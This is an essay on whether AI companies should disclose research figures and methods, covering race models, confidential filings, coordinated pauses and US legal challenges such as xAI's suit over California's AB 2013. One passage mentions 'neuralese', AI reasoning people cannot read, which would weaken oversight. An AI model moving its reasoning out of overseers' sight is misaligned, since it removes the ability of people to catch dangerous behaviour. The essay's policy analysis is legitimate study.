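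Glaeser (2018) studied a different set of state laws that strengthened trade secret protection. Companies that came to rely more on secrecy disclosed less proprietary information but more nonproprietary information, and became less transparent overall. AI companies that publish the share of their code written by AI but not their training methods may be doing something similar.

These studies show how companies behave when they fear disclosure, which is weaker evidence than a measured loss. Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019) come closer to measuring the loss itself. European countries require private companies above a certain size to publish their accounts, and the thresholds vary. Where the rules forced more companies to publish, fewer companies innovated, and innovation became more concentrated in large ones. Accounts contain no methods, which suggests that disclosing summary figures can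 also harm innovation. But the harm seems to fall mainly on smaller companies, which most of the proposals for AI would exempt.

### How long an AI secret lasts

Disclosure can shorten a company's lead by no more than the time the company would otherwise have kept the secret. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms and reported in 1985 that rivals typically learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how it worked within about a year of its development.

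People often cite Epoch AI's 2026 estimate that the best open AI models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. This is a lag in capability, which can be much shorter or longer than how long a firm's secret lasts.

The time a rival takes to match a company's model does not show how long the company kept its methods secret. Suppose a company finds a method that cuts its training compute by two thirds, and a rival matches its model four months later by using three times as much compute. The secret is intact and will save the company money on every later run. If an employee had instead taken the method to the rival on the day the company discovered it, the rival might still have needed four months to prepare the data, find the chips and train a model.

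The estimate also depends on when companies release their models. If a closed developer uses a model internally for three months before release and an open developer releases its own immediately, a four-month gap between releases means a seven-month gap in capabilities. But a company's closest rival is often another closed developer, which may be less than four months behind.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers a rival's model gives to its questions, can shorten the lag without exposing the rival's method. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If this is accurate, selling access to Claude gave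 rivals far more than a published benchmark score could have. An unreleased model is better protected because outsiders can't use it for distillation.

Methods leak mainly through staff. According to a 2025 report by the venture capital firm SignalFire, 80% of recruits at Anthropic and 67% at OpenAI were still in their jobs after two years. At OpenAI's rate, if 20 people know a method, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of them leaves within seven months. If only three people know it, the chance is about 30%. Both estimates assume that people leave independently of one another, and many who leave don't join a rival or don't talk. But the estimates suggest that a method the whole company uses will be much harder to keep secret than one known to a small team.

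Sometimes a rival can match a new capability after seeing only that it is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid its raw reasoning from users. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with a paper describing how it had trained the model. DeepSeek may not have used OpenAI's method, but it found one that worked in about four months.

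This somewhat supports the companies' claim that even the news of a capability is valuable. It also shows that they reveal this news themselves when they release a product. A reporting rule would harm them most if it revealed something before release, which is also when it would be most useful to forecasters.

### Racing to the Precipice

Rivals might also race harder if they knew more. The best-known analysis of this question, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

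Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The higher µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 10, teams usually differ in skill by several points, and a team that drops all its precautions gains only one point. If µ is 0.5, cutting corners can outweigh any difference in skill.

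The model has three information conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's. In each condition, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Public disclosure would move companies from knowing only their own capability to knowing everyone's.

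For example, take two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, in equilibrium each sets its safety level at half its capability. A chooses a safety level of 0.75 and scores 0.75, while B chooses 0.6 and scores 0.6. A wins, with a 25% chance of disaster.

If both capabilities are public, A can't keep its safety level at 0.75. B would see that it could win by lowering its own level to just under 0.45, which would give it nearly a 45% chance of success instead of a loss that it values at zero. To prevent this, A has to cut its safety level to 0.3. It then scores 1.2, which B could match only by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster rises to 70%.

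When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so disclosure makes the race safer when the gap is large. If A's capability is 1.8 and B's is 0.6, the risk is 10% when capabilities are private. When they are public, the risk is zero because A can take every precaution, knowing that B can't catch it.

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have, the paper's equations give these risks of disaster:

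| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The top row is the paper's best-known result, that information can make a race more dangerous. In the next row, where cutting corners matters as much as skill, two fully hostile teams already take so many risks that disclosure adds none. This resembles Kokotajlo's view that AI companies will race about as hard as they can anyway. With less enmity, disclosure makes the race safer, and with five teams it makes almost no difference.

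According to the equations, disclosure raises the risk for two fully hostile teams by at most 15 percentage points, from 12% to 27%, when µ is about 3.3. Armstrong and colleagues explain why disclosure does worse when skill matters more. If capabilities are private, only weak teams take big risks, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. If capabilities are public, a race becomes reckless whenever the top two teams are close. When µ is high, the top two are more likely to be close than to both be weak.

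Most disclosure would reveal less than the model assumes. In its public condition, a team learns exactly how capable its rivals are, but a company that read a rival's capital share or staff survey would learn much less. AI companies already know something about one another from released models and new recruits.

### When the leader might lose

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They model two states that compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. The chance that a state wins depends on its lead, meaning the difference between the two states' scores, and on the decisiveness of the race, *m*:

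chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

With a lead of 0.3, a state wins 57% of the time if *m* is 1, 86% if *m* is 6 and 99.8% if *m* is 20. A state has less reason to cut corners in a race with low decisiveness, because it would accept more danger for only a small improvement in its chances of winning.

This changes how disclosure affects risk. In the main example, with enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. Close rivals who can see each other take the greatest risks in a decisive race, but they also become careful the fastest as luck matters more.

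Nobody has measured *m* for AI. It may be high if more compute reliably produces better models, but low if AGI depends on a discovery that any of several companies might make. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races are less decisive in their early stages, when nobody knows what will work, and more decisive near the end. If they are right, published figures would become more dangerous as AGI gets closer, which is also when they would become more useful as a warning.

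They also find that states take less care when the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well. AI seems closer to this case than to a race in which only the winner can have an accident. Each company bears the full cost of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit, whatever it knows about its rivals.

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it, but they fit it fairly well. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and the United States, which had underestimated Soviet progress, hurried to launch its own four months later. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and made five more by 1990 without setting off a race.

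If the better-informed firms in the patent study raised their R&D by 4%, they were in one sense racing harder, though they also duplicated less of one another's work. The study didn't measure whether they became less careful, which is the danger in both models.

### Sharing methods and sharing results

Neither model distinguishes between telling a rival how far ahead a company is and telling it how to catch up. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) argues that the two have quite different effects.

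If companies share their algorithms and code, they will differ mainly in their computing power and data, so the race will be closer and the leader will lose the ability to pause. Bostrom imagines a company that has built a powerful system but needs another six months to make it controllable. If a secret training method had given the company a seven-month lead, it could do the work and still be a month ahead. If it had published the method, a rival with equal resources could overtake it during the pause.

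The same applies to precautions that make a system slower or less capable. A company that is far ahead can take them and still stay ahead, at least for a while. In a close race with many competitors, at least one is likely to skip them.

Bostrom is less sure about openness on capabilities. It would help governments and the public prepare, and might lead to more safety work when the risk was high. It would also show a government when to take control of a project, which could be good or bad. And it might make the race worse. He notes that the gains in planning require openness only about plans and capabilities, not technical details. This supports reporting results while keeping methods secret, though the race models suggest that reporting results can also do harm.

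He thinks sharing safety techniques is clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Outsiders may add more to safety than to performance, because developers can constantly test whether a system performs well but can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe. Openness about a company's goals can also help, because rivals who expect to benefit from its success have less reason to cut corners to beat it. This amounts to a lower *e* in the models.

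A close race has the advantage of making it harder for one company to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Someone who worries more about concentrated power than about accidents might therefore want companies to share their methods. Bostrom thinks the political effects of a closer race probably increase existential risk on balance, partly because many independent actors would find it harder to coordinate.

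A company could compromise by being open early, when ideas will spread anyway, and closed later, as OpenAI did by being open about GPT-3 and then closed about GPT-4. But Bostrom points out that if a company can reverse its openness, rivals can't treat that openness as a reliable promise to share the benefits.

### Telling only a government or an auditor

Both models predict harm from disclosure because rivals react to it. If a company discloses its secrets only to a regulator or an auditor, and nothing leaks, its rivals still know only their own capabilities. Neither model then gives a reason to expect a more dangerous race between companies, so the argument that disclosure worsens the race is a much weaker objection to confidential filings than to publication.

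Keeping rivals uninformed may be difficult, however, if the regulator acts on what it knows. If it tells a leading company that the company has an eight-month lead and has room to slow down, the company learns how far behind its rivals are. The regulator might speak only when the gap is large, since that is when information makes the race safer. But companies would soon work out that silence meant the gap was small, much as investors infer that companies that don't publish their scores have low ones.

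A government may also be racing other governments. The competitors in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model are states, and a state that begins to receive reports from its AI companies goes from not knowing its own capability to knowing it. This never reduces the risk in either model. In the top row of the table, the risk rises from 0% to 33% because a team that discovers it is weak has a reason to gamble.

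This result shouldn't be taken too literally. It compares a race in which both states are uninformed with one in which both are informed, but American filings wouldn't inform China about its own companies. In the models, states also decide only how much safety to give up for speed, while a real government could use the reports to set minimum precautions for its companies or to negotiate with other countries. Still, a government that learned its companies were falling behind might well press them to hurry.

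AI 2040 instead objects that confidential oversight leaves companies with a reason to race for better methods. Its example is "neuralese", a form of AI reasoning that people can't read. Many researchers want to keep reasoning readable because it helps them catch dangerous behaviour, but each company has a reason to study neuralese in case a rival does so first. If all research were public, a company would have less reason to study it, because it could see that nobody else was doing so and would know that rivals would copy any success of its own. If only government auditors could see the research, the company would still have that incentive, and might also try to persuade the auditors that neuralese was safe.

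The patent evidence partly supports this, since exposed firms innovated less, but firms also learned from their rivals and R&D rose overall. Total transparency would also remove the exclusive rights that patent holders kept, so it would probably reduce the incentive to invent by much more than patent disclosure did. It would slow AI progress only if the weaker incentive outweighed the benefit of everyone having the best methods.

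### False fears and joint slowdowns

Secrecy can also make rivals race to overcome a lead that doesn't exist. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about Soviet missiles might have prevented a dangerous race.

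Their own dates give some reason for doubt, because the United States knew it was ahead and still went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one, but the Manhattan Project went on taking risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Accurate information may prevent a race more easily than it stops one that already has money and institutions behind it.

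AI companies can also cause false fears by exaggerating their progress. A company that hears a competitor has automated a quarter of its research might relax its own precautions to keep up, even if the figure depends on a generous definition of automation. Outsiders who want to prevent this should prefer an audited figure to a company's own claim, but the audit would make the race worse if the real figure were higher than rivals had assumed.

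The best response may depend on how far behind a rival is. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can use a technology before they know how to make it safe. When the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. In those cases, keeping methods secret matters more than hiding the size of the lead.

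Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* proposes that the leader share other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Each side keeps to the deal because it expects to be worse off if it breaks it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology and inspects them to check that they aren't building weapons.

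Disclosure can also let companies slow down together. Suppose two companies are considering a six-month pause. Each gains 10 if both keep to it, loses 30 if it pauses while its rival secretly carries on, and gets 0 if it doesn't join. A company that puts the chance of its rival cheating at 40% expects to lose 6 by pausing, so it refuses. If inspections lower its estimate to 10%, it expects to gain 6 and agrees. It will join whenever its estimate is below 25%.

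The race models leave out this benefit because their teams can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues mention it in passing, and warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs. For a pause, each company needs to know only whether its rival has stopped, and an auditor could confirm that without revealing how capable either company's models are. Exchanging the information directly might also create antitrust problems for the companies.

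AI 2040 favors making the logs public, because a cheater could probably outwit a few overworked auditors but couldn't predict what analyses thousands of outsiders might run. But public logs would also reveal the companies' methods, so the leading company would have lost much of its advantage by the time the pause ended. Auditors could use compute records to check a ban on large training runs without revealing those methods. A ban on looking for better algorithms would be much harder to check, since researchers can do some of that work with very little compute.

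## Whether the law can compel disclosure

A law that made companies publish their methods would probably be challenged in court, at least in the United States. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use, such as land for a road, without just compensation. The government can also take property by regulating it so heavily that it loses most of its value, which lawyers call a regulatory taking.

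If a state makes a company publish a secret training method online, the company can still use the method, but so can its rivals, and nobody can make it secret again. Even if the state gains nothing it can use itself, the company has lost property and can plausibly claim compensation.

### Pesticides and cigarettes

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets. Monsanto had to send health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell a pesticide. Congress changed the rules on secrecy in 1972 and 1978, so the Court considered three groups of data separately.

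| When Monsanto filed the data | The law on secrecy at the time | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No rule either way | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The agency had to protect data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | The agency could disclose health and safety data | No |

The results depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected. In the middle period it filed its data under a promise of secrecy, so the government would have to pay for breaking it. After 1978, Monsanto knew the agency could disclose the data and filed it anyway, because it wanted to sell pesticides. The oldest data may be the closest parallel to AI. The law did not address disclosure then, and the Court thought a company in an industry that had long worried the public should have realised the government might one day favour disclosure.

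Even for the middle period, the Court overturned a lower court's order barring the agency from publishing, because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation afterwards. Congress could therefore require AI companies to publish trade secrets and pay them if a court found the requirement to be a taking.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) gave companies more protection. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to submit a list of each brand's ingredients, which the state could publish if doing so might reduce risks to public health. As Hattingh explains, the federal appeals court in Boston found that the companies had a reasonable expectation of secrecy, although nobody had promised it, because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret.

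The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the lack of a promise of confidentiality. An AI company would cite the cigarette case, and a regulator would cite the ruling on Monsanto's oldest data. The cigarette ruling doesn't bind the federal courts in California, where the leading American developers are based.

### Two imagined rules

Courts usually decide whether a regulation amounts to a taking by weighing three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): the economic harm to the owner, the character of the government's action (including its public purpose), and whether the rule upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment. Courts have no formula for combining these factors. In *Monsanto*, the broken promise was enough by itself to decide the question.

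One hypothetical federal rule would require each frontier developer to publish the training method for every new model within 30 days of release. Another would require each developer to tell a government office every quarter, in confidence, how many chips it used for research.

The publication rule would do much more economic harm than confidential reporting. In the earlier example, a company spent $300m on a method that saves $667m per training run, and publication would give its rivals the same saving. In *Monsanto* the Court looked at the value of the data, not of the whole company, which weakens any government argument that the sum is small for a company worth hundreds of billions. The Court also thought it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use the data after disclosure. On that approach, the company would lose nearly all of the method's value as a secret. Reporting the figure confidentially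 would cost the company little more than the paperwork unless the figure leaked. If a leak would cost $50m and the chance of one is 2% a year, the expected loss is $1m a year.

The character of the government's action also favours the confidential rule, which resembles the tax returns and other private reports that companies already file. The publication rule would give competitors the method, and the public would learn little about how close AGI is. The government would have a better case if outsiders needed the method to find a serious danger, but the company could still ask why an auditor shouldn't examine the method in private.

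A company's expectations depend partly on when it developed its method. If it did so before the law passed, it could say it spent the $300m relying on trade secret protection. For later methods, the government could argue that the company knew the terms when it released its model, as Monsanto did when it submitted pesticide data after 1978. The Supreme Court limited this argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when it held that selling produce such as raisins is not a special benefit for which government can demand property in return. It isn't clear whether a court would treat an AI model more like a pesticide or like raisins.

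The publication rule would therefore probably be a taking for existing methods, and possibly for new ones. The confidential rule almost certainly wouldn't be one. But if the government promised to keep the figures secret forever and later published the old ones, it would be in the same position as the agency that broke its promise to Monsanto. It could avoid this by reserving the right from the start to publish each figure after two years.

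### AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

The main test of these ideas on an AI company so far is a lawsuit over California's AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, this law has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to train generative AI systems that are available to Californians and were released since January 2022.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that California law requires developers to cover in a summary of their training data. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which can be a range), whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The developer must also say how it cleaned the data, when it collected it, and whether it used synthetic data. The law applies to companies of any size but exempts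 some systems for security, aircraft and national defence.

The California law has no exemption for trade secrets, whereas the state laws on frontier safety allow redactions. It also sets no penalty of its own. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that California's attorney general would have to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law.

The summaries of training data would reveal little about progress toward AGI. But if California can't require even a general description of that data, a law requiring companies to publish figures on their research would be unlikely to survive a court challenge.

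xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. According to Goodwin (2026), it asked the court to declare the law unconstitutional and permanently block its enforcement. In January it also sought a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against xAI while the case continued.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims trade secrets in the sources of the company's datasets, their sizes, and how xAI cleans them. It gives the example of a company building a legal model. Most developers might use the courts' own websites, but one might also find useful material on a less obvious site such as Justia. A rival that saw the site on a list could collect the same data. xAI adds that consumers care how well a model performs, not what went into it, so the law would mainly benefit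 competitors.

xAI makes two takings arguments. The bolder one is that AB 2013 takes away its right to exclude others, so the court should find a taking without weighing the Penn Central factors. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no case in which this argument has succeeded for trade secrets. If the court does weigh the factors, xAI argues that it would win on all three. It began developing its models in early 2023, before California introduced the bill in January 2024, so it says it had no reason to expect the law.

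Hattingh replies that California already required disclosures about many products, from cleaning chemicals to cookware. There was no tradition of protecting summaries of AI training data, and a company entering such a new industry should have expected some regulation. xAI's argument is also weaker for Grok-3 and Grok-4. By its own account, it released them in 2025, after the governor had signed AB 2013, although it may have collected some of the training data earlier.

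xAI also argues that the law compels it to speak, and that it is too vague because a "high-level summary" could mean 100 words or 100 pages. California answers that the law asks only for general facts about a product. It says that these facts help people compare AI systems and look for biases, and that xAI hasn't identified any specific secret it would have to publish.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied the preliminary injunction. He allowed the case to continue because California had declined to rule out enforcing the law against xAI, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. But he found xAI's account of its secrets too general because, Mondaq reports, the company had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors' in ways that deserved protection. Courts often let companies describe trade secrets under seal, so xAI could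 probably have given the judge more detail without revealing it to its rivals.

Bernal also thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection than political speech. SoylentNews, reposting a press report, quotes him as saying that "it strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. For example, someone might want to know whether a developer had trained a model on medical data before trusting its medical answers.

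xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Its opening brief in May called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California defended the decision in July, and xAI replied in September that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

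Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that they seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent Ninth Circuit rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But one judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until it does. Companies still have to publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only the preliminary injunction, so even a win for California would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

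### The drug-pricing precedent

In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruled on an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report their costs, profits and reasons when they raise some prices sharply. The state publishes the reports but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires their disclosure. The industry's trade association, PhRMA, argued that any use of this public-interest exception without compensation would be a taking.

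The Ninth Circuit disagreed. It refused to treat publication as an automatic taking and held that none of the Penn Central factors supported PhRMA's challenge to the exception as a whole. By the end of 2023, companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their reports, and Oregon had not published any of them.

This ruling is a serious problem for xAI's bolder argument but less so for its fallback argument. Oregon can decide case by case whether the public needs to know a particular secret, whereas AB 2013 doesn't provide for such a decision. xAI is also challenging AB 2013 as it applies to its own data, so it could still win by showing that the law would force it to reveal a specific, valuable secret.

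### What the companies published

The published summaries make it harder to show that California's law forces developers to reveal trade secrets. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and groups their data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says it began collecting data in about 2018. xAI's summary also uses broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. xAI says it published the summary as a precaution and that the summary reveals no trade secrets. If California accepts it, xAI will, by its own account, have complied without revealing any trade secrets.

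Hattingh thinks it would be highly unusual for summaries as general as OpenAI's and Anthropic's to contain a trade secret. Anthropic had already described its data in similar terms in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which listed public web data, material from third parties and contractors, data from users who had agreed, and data Anthropic had generated itself.

Such general summaries are also less useful to the public. Popular AI notes that an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings may get a source and a date range to check, but no list of individual works.

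The European Union requires more detail on some points. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models there have had to publish a summary of the training content using a template from the European Commission. They must name the largest public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Companies can generally describe the type of privately licensed data they used without naming the datasets.

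The AI Act's preamble calls for the summary to take trade secrets into account. The Commission did this with a template that sets how much detail to require, instead of letting each company redact what it liked. A site such as Justia would appear only if it were among the largest sources. Companies report the amount of text in one of three bands, and the top band starts at 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most frontier models probably fall in that band, so rivals and forecasters learn almost nothing about how much text they were trained on. A template like this would also answer xAI's complaint about not knowing whether to write 100 words or 100 pages.

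### Whether exemptions create expectations

State laws on frontier safety avoid most of xAI's objections by letting companies redact trade secrets. Hattingh warns that this could make stricter laws harder to defend. If states always let AI companies withhold trade secrets, even those that bear on a catastrophic risk, the companies may gain a reasonable expectation of secrecy. A future law that required disclosure would then look more like a taking.

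The cigarette case gives this some support, since the court inferred an expectation from past practice. The Oregon case supports Hattingh's proposed remedy, a public-interest exception. Judge Carlos Bea, who disagreed with his colleagues about free speech, agreed that the takings claim failed because Oregon's trade secret law had long contained such an exception, which made it unreasonable to expect absolute protection. Oregon had never used its power to publish drug companies' secrets, so an exception can apparently help a state even if the state has never used it. In a petition to the Supreme Court, PhRMA (2026) complained that the ruling leaves drug companies with no reasonable expectation of secrecy, and so no way to bring a takings claim.

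The danger is probably smaller for AI. An exemption in a law about safety documents isn't a promise about other laws. Companies also claim an expectation of secrecy without any exemption, as xAI does by relying on ordinary trade secret law. Removing the exemptions would weaken such claims but not eliminate them.

AI secrets also lose their value quickly, so a law that gave a year's notice would increasingly apply to methods companies had developed after it passed. Regular figures on progress hardly raise this problem, because a company can't have relied on the law as it stood in 2026 when it produced its compute figure for the first quarter of 2028. Exemptions matter more for information that stays valuable for years, such as an unusual source of data.

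If California later published the confidential risk summaries that companies filed under SB 53 in 2026, those companies could argue that they were in the same position as Monsanto in the 1970s. A legislature can easily reduce this risk by stating in each exemption that it may narrow the exemption later and that companies should not rely on it for future filings. Hattingh's exception would be stronger because it would also let the public see some secrets now.

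### Compelled speech

A disclosure law can survive the Takings Clause and still violate the First Amendment, which protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. This protection covers facts as well as opinions. Courts apply one of three tests to a law that compels speech:

- Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and a law tightly fitted to it. Few laws pass.
- Intermediate scrutiny, which courts often use for commercial speech, requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest without going much further than necessary.
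- The most lenient test applies to purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product or service, such as a nutrition label.

The outcome often depends on which test the court applies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech, extremism and misinformation. In the Oregon case, the same court treated the reports on drug prices as commercial speech, because they concerned products for sale and meant little apart from those sales. The Oregon law passed intermediate scrutiny, so the court didn't decide whether the lenient test could apply.

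Disclosing how much compute a company used to train a model it sells would probably count as commercial speech on this reasoning. It is less certain that disclosing how much research AI does inside the company would count, since that doesn't describe anything the public can buy. PhRMA (2026) made a similar objection to the Oregon law in a reply brief to the Supreme Court in June, arguing that internal pricing strategies and research costs describe neither the drug nor the terms of a sale.

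On the other hand, Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you* reads the Oregon ruling as reserving strict scrutiny for reports that require a political or ideological statement. Reporting a count of chips would not require one. A rule requiring a company to say how close it was to AGI, or whether its research was moving too fast, would be much riskier, because the answer would be an opinion on a matter of public debate. Regulators would do better to ask for numbers and draw their own conclusions.

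The government would also need a good reason to require disclosure. The Ninth Circuit noted that consumer curiosity alone is generally not enough. Oregon could point to buyers who needed better information to negotiate prices. A law on research automation would need a different purpose, such as giving officials time to prepare for dangerous capabilities, and evidence that the figures would help. The court also saw no authority for considering confidentiality when deciding whether the reports were protected speech. So although a confidential filing is much safer than publication under the Takings Clause, its advantage under the First Amendment is less certain.

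Some free-speech advocates side with the state rather than the companies. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the brief that the institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed in support of California. In the brief, the institute argues that large technology companies control most of the information about how their systems work, and that transparency laws can help people make informed choices as consumers and citizens.

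### Antitrust and rival companies

If a disclosure law failed in court, companies could still agree to share information with one another, but this might violate antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information isn't automatically illegal, and courts usually weigh its benefits against its effect on competition. The antitrust risk is greatest when a few companies dominate a market and exchange current or future plans. Three AI companies that told each other their release dates and next year's compute budgets could easily use the information to compete less.

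An agreement to slow down is riskier than an exchange of figures, because it directly limits competition. Companies might defend it by arguing that the race is dangerous, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers had banned competitive bidding because they thought it led to unsafe buildings. The Court held that they could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies would have a better chance of defending a narrow safety standard if they could show that it was needed to prevent a particular harm.

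A neutral intermediary can reduce the problem. An auditor could collect compute logs from each company and report only that all of them were following a safety rule, or give them a total that hid individual figures. For years, American antitrust agencies treated some surveys as safe if a third party ran them, the data was more than three months old, and each statistic combined data from at least five companies, with none contributing more than 25%. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, but it still gives some idea of their concerns.

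Frontier AI companies might struggle to meet those old conditions. The pooled chip figures in the earlier example came from only three firms, and the largest contributed 44% of the total. Using an intermediary isn't a complete defence either. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected data from competing meat processors, and alleged that its detailed reports helped them compete less.

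Companies can avoid much of the antitrust risk by reporting separately to a government that doesn't pass the figures on to rivals. They could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a plan, though this doesn't stop private lawsuits. Companies would need more protection to coordinate a pause. Congress could pass an exemption, or the government could use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting order. That Act lets officials approve some voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims if they follow the approved terms.
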